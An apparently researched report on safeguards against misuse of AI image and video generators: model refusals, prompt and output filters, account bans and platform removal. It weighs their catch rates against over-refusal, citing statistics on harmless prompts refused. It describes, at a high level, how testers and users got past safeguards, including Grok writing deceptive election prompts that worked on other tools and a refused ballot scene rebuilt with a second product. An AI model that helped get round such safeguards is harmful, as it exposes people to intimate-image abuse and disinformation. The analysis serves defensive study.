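# Model refusals, filters, account bans and platform takedowns: where misuse of AI image and video generators is stopped

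## What stands between a request and a harmful image that people see?

AI image and video generators turn a written description, often together with an uploaded photograph, into a new picture or clip. OpenAI says its models alone produce more than 3 billion images a week, according to The Next Web. Most of these are presumably harmless. For the rest, someone can intervene at several points. The model can decline the request, and separate checks can block the text or the finished picture. The provider can close the user's account. If the picture gets out anyway, the social network where it appears can take it down. This report calls each of these points a layer of protection, or layer.

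### The kinds of harm

The largest group of victims suffers sexual harm. Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means sexual images of real people made or shared without their consent, including images made with AI. If the person shown is a child, the image is also child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which is illegal to create or possess in the US. Women and girls suffer most of this harm. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) cites a study which found that 19 of 20 popular "nudify" apps, which turn photos of clothed people into nude images, specialised in undressing women. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF, 2026), a British charity that traces child abuse images online, found more AI-made child abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) gives the counts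 as 6,310 for the first half of 2026 and 4,512 for 2025.

Deceptive images of public figures and events got most of the early attention. Raza (2026), in *The Deepfakes We Missed*, reviewed incident data for 2022 to 2026 and found no documented case in which a fake video decided an election in 2024, the year that researchers and governments had prepared for, though a fake can do damage without changing a result. Intimate images of classmates and acquaintances did increase, and so did fraud. In 2024 a finance employee at the engineering firm Arup transferred $25 million after a video call in which every other participant was synthetic. But much of the fraud that Raza counts uses cloned voices over the telephone, which image filters can't stop.

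Image generators can also produce dangerous instructions, because they can draw labelled diagrams and pages of text. A user who cannot get a recipe for a pathogen from a chatbot might ask for it as an infographic. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a biological-risk policy that covers every input and output image. OpenAI applies the policy as a precaution, even though its tests had put the models below its own threshold for high biological risk.

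### One request, from prompt to post

Suppose a pupil copies a classmate's photo from social media, uploads it to an image generator and asks for a sexualised version. The classmate is fifteen, so the image would be both non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) and child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

The request first reaches a model, either the generator or a chat model that passes requests on to it. In a *model refusal*, this model itself declines the request because its developer trained it to. It may instead give a *safe completion*, which turns the harmful request into a harmless image. For example, the pupil might get back a picture of the classmate in a raincoat. *A Safety Report* describes Google's Nano Banana Pro rewriting prompts in roughly this way, whereas ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 tends either to block a request or, if someone gets past its filters, to produce something highly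 toxic. The model works from the words and the photo, which don't establish who the girl is, whether she agreed or exactly how old she is.

A *prompt filter* is a separate classifier or reasoning model that checks the text and the uploaded photo before generation. The provider controls this too, but it is a different system from the chat model, so a user who persuades the chat model to comply may still be blocked by the filter. OpenAI's card lists policy checks by a language model as "upstream refusals", but a block by a separate check counts here as a filter. Many providers also use *hash matching* on uploads, which compares a file's fingerprint with those of known abusive images. This would not stop the pupil, because an ordinary school portrait is not on the list. To catch abuse images that are not yet known, Runway, a company that makes video generators, adds a classifier to its hash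 checks, as McDowell (2026) explains in *Our Approach to Child Safety*. That classifier would not help much either, because the uploaded photo is innocent and the pupil's intent shows only when the photo and the text are checked together.

If the request gets through, the generator produces the image, and an *output filter*, again a separate classifier or reasoning model, checks it before the user sees it. Because this is the first layer that can examine the finished image, it can catch harmful content that an innocently worded prompt concealed. For video, OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* lists output frames and audio transcripts among the material that the company's safety models check.

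The layers so far mostly judge one request at a time. *Account enforcement*, which includes warnings, suspensions, bans and reports to the authorities, is aimed at the user. The provider can look back over an account's history and notice that the pupil tried eleven phrasings in one evening. Enforcement comes after the fact, sometimes long after. OpenAI says in *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) that it bans anyone who tries to generate or upload CSAM and reports them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the CyberTipline, the US system for reporting suspected child sexual exploitation. The company adds that some banned users come back under new accounts. The provider knows less if the pupil uses another company's app that calls the model. The app's developer then holds the account, and the provider can tell users apart only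 if the developer attaches a stable identifier to each request, as OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* advises.

Once the picture is on the pupil's phone, the provider cannot call it back. Control passes to the *distribution platform*, the social network or other service where people post and see images. The platform can see the post, how it spreads and any complaints about it, but not the prompt. It often acts only when someone complains. Since May 2026, the TAKE IT DOWN Act in the United States has given platforms 48 hours from a report to remove an intimate image posted without consent, according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026). Hash matching is much more useful at this stage than it was at upload, because once a moderator has confirmed one copy, the platform can look for others. The British regulator Ofcom now recommends it for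 intimate images, as Biometric Update's *UK regulator backs automated systems to detect explicit deepfakes* reports. *Provenance data*, which is metadata or an invisible watermark showing that an image was made with AI, helps the classmate less. Ofcom's *Deepfake Defences* (2024) notes that proving a sexual deepfake false does little to undo its harm.

A harmful image may never be posted publicly. Raza notes that in the South Korean school cases of August 2024, which involved more than 500 schools and thousands of victims, the images spread mainly through encrypted messaging groups. A platform's moderators can review little of what is shared in such groups.

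All of this assumes that the pupil picked a tool with these layers. A nudify app may have none, and the same is true of an *open-weight model*, whose files anyone can download and run without the developer's filters or accounts. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of nudification on the message board 4chan, found that the main open models in use there were the Stable Diffusion family and Wan, and that both lacked effective protections. That leaves the tool's suppliers, such as the host that stores the model's files, the app store that lists the app and the payment firm that collects the fee. Ding and colleagues' map of the trade has eleven categories of technology, including search engines and advertising platforms. A supplier can examine a listing or a merchant's account, but it can't see the pupil's request. It acts on the whole tool at once, often after journalists or state prosecutors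 have complained.

### Five meanings of "stopped"

A company that says it stopped an abuse may mean any of five things, and for the classmate they are far apart.

| What "stopped" means | Layer responsible | What is left afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Not made | Model refusal, safe completion or prompt filter | A pupil who can try again |
| Made but not shown | Output filter | The same; the image existed, but the pupil never got it |
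| User cut off | Account enforcement | Any image the pupil had already saved, and the option of a new account |
| Image removed after some people saw it | Distribution platform | Viewers who remember it, and their copies |
| Tool withdrawn | Model host, app store, payment firm or court | Images already made, and copies of the tool elsewhere |

Withdrawing the tool can be the easiest of these measures to get around, because users can share copies elsewhere. In April 2025, Civitai, a site that hosts image models, banned models of real people's likenesses. Users downloaded more than 5,000 of them and re-uploaded them to Hugging Face, a larger host, according to reporting that Ding and colleagues cite.

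### From attempts to views

Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, describe a "Misuse Chain": somebody acquires the capability and misuses it, the misuse does harm by some route, and others respond. For images, a multiplication captures most of this:

views of harmful images = attempts × share generated × share shown × views per image before removal

The share generated is the fraction of attempts that produce a harmful image, and the share shown is the fraction of those images that reach the user. If users make 10,000 attempts in a month and the model and prompt filter stop nine in ten, the generator makes 1,000 harmful images. An output filter that blocks four in five of them leaves 200. If an average of 50 people see each one before a platform removes it, the total is 10,000 views. Halving any one of the four factors (attempts, share generated, share shown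 or views per image) halves that total, so in principle it does not matter which layer improves.

In practice the factors affect one another, because people who are blocked try again, so the number of attempts rises as the share that produce an image falls. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of success, independently of the others. A user who makes fifty attempts then has a 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, chance of getting at least one image. If the user is banned after the fifth attempt, the chance is about 10%. A filter that blocks nearly every request can therefore be a poor defence against a persistent user, and much of the value of account enforcement comes from limiting how many attempts that user can make.

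Layers can also fail on the same requests. A prompt filter that misses 10% of bad requests and an output filter that misses 20% of bad images would together let 2% through if their errors were unrelated. If both use similar models that tend to miss the same things, the figure could be as high as 10%. The share of bad images that the output filter lets through therefore has to be measured on images that got past the earlier layers, not in a general test of the filter.

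The number of people who see an image is only a rough measure of its harm. Ofcom sorts deepfakes by whether they demean, defraud or disinform, and the intended audience differs for each. Disinformation has to reach many people, while fraud may only have to reach the person with authority to make a payment. A demeaning image can do its damage among a few classmates, or through a blackmailer's threat to publish it. With dangerous instructions, the only viewer who matters is the person who asked, so fast removal from social networks does almost nothing. Even where the number of viewers does matter, it is hard to measure. Ofcom found in 2024 that most public information concerned how many deepfakes were online, with much less on how many people had seen them.

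### Recall and over-refusal

*Recall* is the share of violating items that a filter catches. *Over-refusal* is declining or blocking a request that the provider's rules allow. Neither recall nor the over-refusal rate means much alone. For example, a filter that blocked everything would have perfect recall.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests break the rules, and a filter blocks 8 of them along with 20 of the 990 permitted requests. Its recall is 80% and its over-refusal rate is about 2%, but 20 of the 28 requests it blocked were permitted. If the provider makes the filter stricter, so that it blocks 9 of the 10 but also 100 permitted requests, recall rises to 90% and over-refusal to about 10%. The stricter filter blocks one more harmful request and 80 more legitimate ones.

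False alarms outnumber correct blocks because bad requests are rare, and better filters reduce this imbalance without eliminating it. Anderljung and Hazell expected in 2023 that content filters on image prompts would most likely produce many more false alarms than correct ones. They suggested that a crude filter might reject any mention of "breast stroke" but allow a request for a horse lying in a puddle of red liquid. Intent is even harder to filter for, because the same picture of a politician may be satire or disinformation depending on what the user does with it later, and the filter has to block or allow the request before then. A platform that acts after the image has spread has more information, which is why Anderljung and Hazell think later measures are often better targeted. For the classmate, however, later action is worse. How many mistaken blocks a provider should accept to stop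 more harmful images depends on the harm. Few people would object to many mistaken blocks if they kept sexual images of children from being made, but the same rate would be hard to defend for political cartoons.

### Three kinds of evidence

Providers' tests are the most detailed evidence on the model and the filters. A company writes or collects prompts meant to produce forbidden images, runs them through its system and counts how many images get through. The better tests also measure wrongful refusals. OpenAI (2025), for example, scored its GPT-4o image generator on whether it produced output that violated policy and whether it refused requests that complied with policy. The main weakness is that the company chooses the prompts, so the test doesn't measure how often the system fails in ordinary use, as OpenAI warns in its card for Images 2.5. Tests for CSAM are even more limited, because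 US law makes it illegal to probe a model with such material, even if it is simulated.

Counts of enforcement actions, such as bans, reports and removals, come from real users. Their main weakness is that a count can rise because misuse grew, because detection improved or because one company changed what it reports. NCMEC received 67,000 CyberTipline reports connected with generative AI in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Amazon's AI services sent 1.1 million of the 2025 reports, with no information that anyone could act on. According to NCMEC's data page, they concerned material in AI training datasets. Amazon said none of its roughly 380,000 reports in the first half of the year were of AI-generated material, according to Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre; automated scans had matched known images of real victims. Users who uploaded a file in an attempt to make CSAM, the category closest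 to the pupil's request, account for a little over 30,000 reports.

Before-and-after data from incidents, such as the chatbot Grok's mass undressing of people in images on the social network X in January 2026, come closest to showing what a layer does under real pressure. Their main weakness is that the company, its users and the regulators tend to change their behaviour within the same few days, so it is hard to attribute a fall in abuse to any one measure.

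## How much do the model's own refusals stop?

A model refusal is the provider's earliest chance to stop the pupil's request. Outsiders often can't tell a refusal from a filter block, because the user gets no image in either case. The provider can separate the two by running the same prompts with and without the model's refusals, and OpenAI has published one such comparison.

### How a refusal arises

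ChatGPT users ask a chat model for pictures, and it decides whether to call the image generator. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), which covers the generator added to ChatGPT in March 2025, calls the chat model the first line of defence. The chat model learns to refuse requests during post-training, the later stage of training in which a developer shapes how a model behaves. When it judges that a request breaks the rules, it replies in text without calling the generator. For example, when asked in 2024 for a picture of ballot drop box stuffing, ChatGPT replied that it was "unable to create an image" that might seem to promote election fraud (Michigan Public, 2024).

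A developer can also train a model towards safe completions. OpenAI did this for the thinking mode of ChatGPT Images 2.0, in which a reasoning model works through the request before the generator produces an image. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) credits this training for the much smaller share of violating images that thinking mode produced on hostile prompts. Safe completions can be hard to classify. If a user asks for a gory battlefield and gets one without gore, a test that counts refusals records none, although the model declined part of the request.

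Developers can also remove sexual or violent images from the training data, so that the generator draws them badly instead of refusing. For its Images 2.5 models, OpenAI used safety classifiers to reduce explicit material, including sexual content involving minors. Such filtering may be the only safeguard built into a downloadable model. It does little to prevent images whose parts are all harmless, such as a fake government memo, which needs only a letterhead and some text.

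The "upstream refusals" in OpenAI's cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 are prompt filters, not decisions by the chat model. Neither card has a separate figure for what the chat model declines, so the best measure is still from March 2025, for a system that OpenAI has since replaced.

### OpenAI's comparison with and without refusals

OpenAI asked outside testers to get forbidden images out of the system using any tactics they could think of. It turned thousands of their conversations into an automated test and ran it in two setups, one with only the prompt and output filters active and one in which the chat model could also refuse.

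Adding the model's own refusals to the filters cut unsafe results from 4.5% to 2.9%, a reduction of a little over a third. It also raised wrongful refusals from 5.9% to 14.4%.

OpenAI also published results for machine-written attacks, for prompts modelled on real use and for separate kinds of harm. Each percentage below is one minus OpenAI's score.

| Prompts | Unsafe results: filters only → with refusals | Wrongful refusals: filters only → with refusals |
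|---|---|---|
| Outside testers, all topics | 4.5% → 2.9% | 5.9% → 14.4% |
| Outside testers, erotic images (364 examples) | 2.9% → 2.1% | 8.8% → 11.6% |
| Outside testers, violent, abusive or hateful images (1,266) | 8.6% → 4.8% | 8.3% → 20.5% |
| Machine-written, all topics | 3.1% → 2.5% | 10.1% → 17.0% |
| Machine-written, instructions for illicit activities (309) | 2.8% → 2.3% | 2.6% → 5.2% |
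| Modelled on real use | 7.1% → 6.8% | 0.4% → 0.7% |

Refusals had the most effect on violent, abusive and hateful images, cutting unsafe results by more than two fifths. They also hindered lawful users most in this category, where the system refused one permitted request in five. Whether a violent picture is acceptable depends on its purpose, and OpenAI admits that it is hard to distinguish gratuitous from documentary violence, or bullying from self-deprecating humour. The filters had left far fewer unsafe erotic images for refusals to stop.

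On the prompts modelled on real use, refusals had almost no effect on how much forbidden content got through or how many permitted requests were blocked. The outside testers were probing the edges of the policy, so their permitted requests presumably resembled forbidden ones. Ordinary requests, such as one for a birthday card, will rarely be refused by mistake.

The comparison probably understates what refusals could do alone, because it doesn't count refusals of requests that a filter would also have stopped. OpenAI published no run with refusals but no filters, which would show how much protection was left if the filters failed. It also didn't publish how many of the conversations asked for something permitted, so nobody can work out how many permitted requests the system blocked for each unsafe image it prevented.

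### The same requests to several products

Outside researchers can send the same requests to several products and compare the results, though they can't turn off individual safeguards. Many have made these comparisons using requests about elections.

In early 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024), a campaign group, tested Midjourney, ChatGPT Plus, Microsoft's Image Creator and Stability AI's DreamStudio with 40 prompts about the US presidential election. The four tools produced election disinformation in 41% of cases. Midjourney did so in 65% of its runs, while ChatGPT Plus and Image Creator blocked every prompt about a candidate, according to Verdict. When the group tested images of named politicians, Midjourney failed 40% of the time and ChatGPT about 3% (TAG24, *AI tool creates deceptive Biden and Trump images*). *Grok AI’s New Image Generator Is a Willing Misinformation Superspreader*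 (Brewster and Rubinson, 2024) found that the image generator in Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, was at least 35% more likely to make false images about major news topics than Midjourney or DALL-E, OpenAI's generator at the time.

In 2024, OpenAI had a blanket rule against depicting public figures. In the month before that year's election, it rejected more than 250,000 requests for pictures of the candidates and their running mates (Greene, 2025). A model or a filter can apply such a rule, and none of these numbers shows which one did. In March 2025, the company dropped the rule for adult public figures and allowed satire and historical scenes, within its limits on violence, hate and erotic content. Its lead on model behaviour wrote in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* that OpenAI was moving away from "blanket refusals in sensitive areas" and towards preventing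 real-world harm.

Google's Nano Banana Pro refused even less. Chomnalez and Rubinson (2025), in *Google’s New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader*, asked it for images to support 30 false claims about politicians, public health and well-known brands. It produced images for all 30, so the usual doubt about which layer blocked a request doesn't arise.

The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested a wider range of products between February and August 2026. Its researchers first asked chatbots to write 100 prompts for deceptive election images. Lawrence Norden of the Center says in an interview, *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), that most declined because this would help spread disinformation. These look like true model refusals, since the chatbots gave their reasons in conversation. Grok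 wrote the prompts and said that election disinformation was not a disallowed activity. Norden guesses that it was relying on a list in the instructions that xAI gives it. Using Grok's prompts, the researchers got deceptive images from every image tool they tried, despite the other chatbots' refusals.

In October, Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, reran the image tests on six generators and found real safety improvements at only one company. Details in Ahmed (2026), *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, suggest that the company was OpenAI. ChatGPT had occasionally produced realistic fakes in the first round, but now answered election-fraud prompts with cartoons. Its fast mode had been willing to make a fake Homeland Security memo look genuine in the first round. This time it drew a cartoon, and the slower mode refused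 outright. Meta AI, by contrast, produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, though it garbled some of the text.

Ahmed describes cases but doesn't give a refusal rate for each product. The cases show that refusals can differ between two modes of one product and change within months. The cartoons probably come from the model or from instructions OpenAI gave it, because a filter can block a picture but can't draw a different one.

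Ahmed is sceptical of such safe completions because they can give the user most of the scene they wanted, and would prefer an outright refusal for some requests. When the team asked a tool from the video company Runway for a scene of someone tampering with mail ballots, it produced the scene with ordinary mail instead. The researchers then easily replaced the mail with ballots using another company's product.

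The clearest comparison for sexual images is *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, May 2025), which tested five systems on 1,785 harmful prompts, about 200 in each of nine categories, and 1,800 harmless prompts that looked risky. For DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT, the researchers used 100 prompts per category because they had to check the replies by hand.

| System | Harmful sexual prompts refused | Harmless prompts in the sexual category refused | All harmful prompts refused | All harmless prompts refused |
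|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen 3 (Google) | 100% | 68% | 48.6% | 29.1% |
| DALL-E 3 through the API (OpenAI) | 98.5% | 34% | 57.2% | 18.5% |
| DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 100% | 36.5% | 76.3% | 51.7% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro (Black Forest Labs) | 99.5% | 62% | 54.6% | 35.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large (Stability AI) | 16.5% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 2.0% |

Every system except Stable Diffusion refused nearly all the sexual requests. Cheng and colleagues counted an error message, a written refusal or a blacked-out picture as a refusal, so for most systems their test can't show whether the model or a filter blocked the request. The exception is Stable Diffusion, where the model itself rejects nothing and the 16.5% refusal rate consists of images that an added output filter caught.

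A later test gave worse results. *A Safety Report* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Nano Banana Pro and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 on 315 toxic prompts in eight categories. Refusal rates for sexual prompts reached only 52%. The two studies used different prompts, so this doesn't prove that safeguards got weaker. Across all categories, both models refused about 21% of prompts. As in the earlier study, these refusals include filter blocks. Nano Banana Pro had a safe outcome for 52% of prompts and Seedream for 40%. (The paper's summary gives 60% and 48%, but the gap is 12 points either way.) Since the models refused about equally often, the difference must come from the images they produced, which Nano Banana Pro more often softened. Refusals can also be circumvented. On prompts built to defeat safeguards, the safe scores were 54% for Nano Banana Pro and 20% for Seedream.

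Both studies used only written prompts. Neither tested edits to a photograph of a real person, which is what the pupil wants, and neither included an image generator from xAI, Midjourney or Meta.

The model's own contribution seems to vary by subject. In OpenAI's test of Sunburst, one of its two Images 2.5 models, only 10% of the sexual prompts meant to break the rules ended in a safe image, and the safeguards blocked 89%. Of the political prompts, 90% ended in a safe image and 9% were blocked. Some of the safe images may owe more to weak prompts than to the model's training.

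### The harmless requests that systems refuse

Cheng and colleagues built their harmless prompts by having a language model write requests with alarming words but innocent meanings, such as a tutorial on setting off fireworks to destroy infrastructure in the video game Minecraft. They kept only prompts that another model often refused. The refusal rates are therefore far higher than an ordinary user would encounter, so they are more useful for comparing subjects than for estimating everyday refusals.

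Excluding Stable Diffusion, the systems on average refused 59% of the harmless prompts that touched on crime, 50% of those in the sexual category and 42% of those about violence. The next highest rate was 37%, for prompts about individuals' private information, such as James Bond's driving record. The people in these prompts were fictional or the information was harmless, but ChatGPT refused 88% of them.

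The models refused an average of 22% of prompts that mention ethnic, religious or other groups without demeaning them, with FLUX highest at 34.5%. Cheng and colleagues also cite reports that Google's Gemini in 2024 rejected requests for images of white people while accepting similar ones for other groups. In the copyright category, which artists and teachers are most likely to notice, the average was 16%, but ChatGPT refused 47%. Besides these errors, providers refuse some requests on purpose. OpenAI's March 2025 generator, for example, refused any request for the style of a living artist. The benchmark has no separate category for medical or news pictures, although news photographs often show violence and crime.

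The test used the same image model, DALL-E 3, through the API and through ChatGPT. ChatGPT's refusal rate was 19 percentage points higher for harmful prompts and 33 points higher for harmless ones. Cheng and colleagues suspect that OpenAI set stricter filters for the general public. Another possible cause is the chat model, which stands between the user and the generator in ChatGPT and can refuse requests itself. That would fit OpenAI's own comparison, in which chat-model refusals also increased wrongful refusals by more percentage points than they improved safety. Newer products may behave differently. In *API Issue*, a complaint on OpenAI's forum, a developer reports that the API for the later gpt-image-2 blocked requests that ChatGPT always fulfilled, though this is one person's experience.

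Cheng and colleagues found that systems that refused more harmless prompts were generally safer, with a rank correlation of 0.898 between over-refusal and safety (1 would mean that the two orderings matched exactly). But refusing more harmless prompts didn't always make a system safer. In the crime category, ChatGPT refused 74% of the harmless prompts and 67% of the harmful ones. One system refused to design a video game scene in which the player plans heroin smuggling routes, but accepted a request for a realistic scene of smugglers doing the same. Both prompts contain the word "heroin", so that alone can't explain the difference, and Cheng and colleagues suspect a serious flaw in how these systems decide what to refuse.

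An alternative to refusing a risky request is to rewrite it. Cheng and colleagues tried this on the harmless prompts. In the crime category, rewriting cut ChatGPT's refusals from 74% to 3% and Imagen's from 48% to 2%, but only 44% of the rewritten prompts kept their original meaning. In the sexual category, 66% kept their meaning, and Imagen still refused half of the rewritten prompts. Safe completions could similarly give lawful users a different picture from the one they asked for, and this would not show up in a count of refusals.

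### The case for refusals and the case against

The best argument for refusals is that they act before an image exists. This matters most for sexual images of children, because making one is already an offence in the US. A chat model can also use the whole conversation. If a pupil mentioned three messages earlier that a classmate is fifteen, the model can take that into account, while a filter that checks only the final prompt would miss it. A model that declines in words can also explain why and offer an alternative, which gives a nurse who wants a wound-care diagram a chance to clarify the request.

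This advantage has shrunk somewhat since 2025. OpenAI trained the filter in its Images 2.5 system to reason about the user's intent, and the filter now analyses uploaded photos together with the prompt to detect malicious edits. A filter that can read context well can do much of what OpenAI once left to the chat model.

The main objection to refusals is that they also block lawful requests, especially for violence in art and journalism, although OpenAI's figures suggest that violent and hateful images are where refusals add most to what the filters stop. Refusals also work one conversation at a time. The pupil can try another company's product or open a new chat, where a model without a record of earlier attempts treats the request as the first.

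Finally, some abusive requests look harmless, so the chat model has no reason to refuse them. OpenAI acknowledges that people may use its generator to bully someone in ways that only the victim would recognise, such as a private joke about a classmate.

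## What do filters on prompts and images catch?

If the chat model accepts a harmful request, the provider's filters can still block it before or after the image is made. In OpenAI's April 2026 tests of ChatGPT Images 2.0, the filters caught 96% of the forbidden images made in the fast "instant" mode and 87.5% of those made in the slower thinking mode. In both modes, a little under 1% of the images were forbidden ones that the filters would have let through to the user. The filters work much better on some harms than on others, and outside researchers have repeatedly got past them.

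### How a filter applies a written policy

The simpler kind of filter is a classifier with a fixed list of harms. OpenAI offers developers a free one, described in its *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). A developer sends it text or an image, and it returns a yes-or-no flag and a score for each category of harm. The developer can choose how high a score must be for an app to block the request. But the categories come with the model, so a developer who wants to ban fake court documents, for example, can't simply add them to the list.

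For its own image generator, OpenAI uses what it calls a safety reasoning model, which takes in both text and images and is trained to reason about content policies. In principle, a provider can change what such a filter blocks by editing the policy. For Images 2.0, OpenAI gave the model a new biological-risk policy for images. It isn't clear whether this took any retraining, since OpenAI also credits new training for recent improvements in its filters.

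OpenAI introduced the new policy because a bioweapons expert judged that a few of the infographics its testers had requested were accurate enough to help a novice make dangerous substances such as biotoxins. OpenAI then tested the filter on 772 images of this kind. It reports that recall and precision (the share of blocked items that break the rules) were comparable to those of its text filters, but gives neither number.

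OpenAI checks each request twice before generating an image. Safety classifiers did the first check in Images 2.0, and language models do it in Images 2.5, from September 2026. A safety reasoning model does the second check and also checks the finished image.

### Instant and thinking modes of ChatGPT Images 2.0

OpenAI wrote 3,112 prompts meant to produce forbidden images in all the categories it tracks, such as violence and sexual content. An automated grader decided which images broke the policy, using the consensus of ten judgements on each. OpenAI tested each filter separately on the same set of forbidden images to see how many it would have caught.

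Thinking mode's total is higher because it produced so few forbidden images on the first run that OpenAI ran the same prompts again to collect more.

| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke policy | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Of these, caught by the output filter | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Caught by the prompt filter | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
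| Caught by at least one filter | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| Missed images as a share of all images | 0.87% | 0.84% |

Thinking mode, which OpenAI trained to give safe completions, made forbidden images less than a third as often as instant mode. Forbidden images still reached the user about as often in both modes, because the filters missed more than three times as large a share of the ones made in thinking mode. If the filters had caught the same share as in instant mode, about 18 forbidden images from thinking mode would have got through instead of 58.

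This is probably because the remaining images were harder to catch. The thinking model probably softens openly violent prompts, whose results the filters would probably have caught anyway. That leaves requests whose harm the model missed, and a prompt filter that works from the same words may miss it too. Consistent with this explanation, the prompt filter's recall fell by 29 percentage points between the modes, while recall for the output filter, which can analyse the picture, fell by only 10. Another possible cause is that the model can search the web and work out much of the picture itself in thinking mode, so some of the harmful content may never have been in the user's prompt.

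Safe completions still help because the model produces fewer forbidden images. If the filters failed completely, users would see forbidden images in 6.7% of these attempts with thinking mode, instead of 22%. But a provider can't estimate the benefit of a better model by assuming that its filters will keep catching the same proportion of what the model produces.

OpenAI reports that 99.1% of outputs were safe in instant mode and 99.2% in thinking mode. Most of these were images that broke no rule, which made up 78% of all images in instant mode and 93% in thinking mode. Of the images that did break a rule, the filters caught 96.1% in instant mode and 87.5% in thinking mode. The difference between the two modes in the share of all outputs that were unsafe (0.9% and 0.8%) is far too small to distinguish from chance. Because OpenAI reran its prompts in thinking mode, the 58 missed images may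 come from fewer than 58 prompts.

The automated grader is a more serious weakness. It may miss some of the same forbidden images as the filters, and the test would then count those images as harmless. If that happened with 30 images in instant mode, the filters' combined recall would be 92% instead of 96%, and the leak would double to 1.8%. OpenAI hasn't published a check of the grader against human reviewers in its cards for Images 2.0 or 2.5, though it acknowledges in the 2.5 card that automated labels may contain errors.

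A failure rate of just under 1% can still let many forbidden images through. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that people make 4 billion images a week with the company's tools. If people tried one prompt as hostile as those in the test for every 10,000 images made (an invented rate), they would try 400,000 a week, and about 3,500 forbidden images would get through.

### Do the two filters miss the same images?

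OpenAI's counts for Images 2.0 are detailed enough to show whether its two filters tend to make the same mistakes.

In instant mode, the output filter missed 87 of the 685 forbidden images (12.7%), and the prompt filter missed 156 (22.8%). If their errors were unrelated, both filters would miss about 20 of the same images (12.7% × 22.8% = 2.9%). They both missed 27, so their errors overlap somewhat more than unrelated errors would, though a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in twenty. At worst, the prompt filter could have missed all 87 images that the output filter missed, and all 87 would have got through.

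In thinking mode, the output filter missed 23.1% and the prompt filter 52.2%. If their errors were unrelated, both filters would have missed about 56 of the same images, and they missed 58. The higher share of missed images in this mode therefore comes from each filter doing worse on the images that were left, not from a shared blind spot.

By the same counts, 156 forbidden images would have reached users in instant mode if OpenAI had used only the prompt filter, and 87 if it had used only the output filter. The output filter is therefore better at keeping images from users, but it acts only after an image has been made, which matters for a sexual image of a child even if nobody sees it. In live use the prompt filter goes first. In instant mode it would have kept 529 of the 685 forbidden images from being made, and the output filter would have caught another 129. In thinking mode the prompt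 filter would have prevented 222 of 464, fewer than half, and the output filter would have caught another 184.

OpenAI has since changed the prompt check. In Images 2.5 it relies on language models, which may resemble the safety reasoning model more closely than the older classifiers did. That could make the check more accurate, but also more likely to make the same mistakes as the reasoning model. OpenAI reports only one combined figure for blocks in Images 2.5, so outsiders can't repeat the overlap calculation for it.

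### Sexual images, political images and wrongdoing

The results for Images 2.5 are broken down by type of harm. The table shows those for Sunburst, one of its two models. The last column, calculated from OpenAI's percentages, shows the share of prompts that the filters blocked, excluding prompts that ended in a safe image.

| Type of prompt | Safe image | Blocked | Forbidden image shown | Blocked, as a share of prompts without a safe image |
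|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 99% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 97% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 96% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% | 100% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 95% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 96% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 94% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 78% |
| Other | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% | 94% |

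Blocking accounted for nearly all of the protection against sexual prompts and little of it against political ones, so a fault in the filters would probably do the most damage with sexual images. But OpenAI doesn't say at which stage the blocks happened. Some of the blocked sexual prompts might have produced harmless images if let through, so the last column probably makes the filters look a little more accurate than they are.

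The filters did worst on wrongdoing. OpenAI doesn't explain why, but a plausible reason is that the harm in such pictures often lies in their text. Nudity and blood are visible, but to recognise dangerous instructions, a filter has to read them and assess whether they would work. A forged document may also look exactly like a genuine one.

Some of these differences may rest on very few prompts. OpenAI doesn't give the number in each category, but its percentages are consistent with as few as 193 sexual prompts, one of which got through, and 245 wrongdoing prompts, seven of which did. The perfect score on extremism could come from only 39 prompts. In a sample that small, there could easily be no leaks even if the true leak rate were several per cent.

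The table has no separate row for requests like the pupil's, a sexualised edit of a classmate's photo. OpenAI puts fabricated or compromising depictions of real people under "Other", along with religious satire, attempts to defeat the safeguards and requests based on an uploaded image. This seems to be the largest category, with about 900 prompts and 15 leaks, but it's impossible to tell how many of the 15 showed a real person. OpenAI runs extra evaluations for high-risk content involving minors, but the table has no separate results for them.

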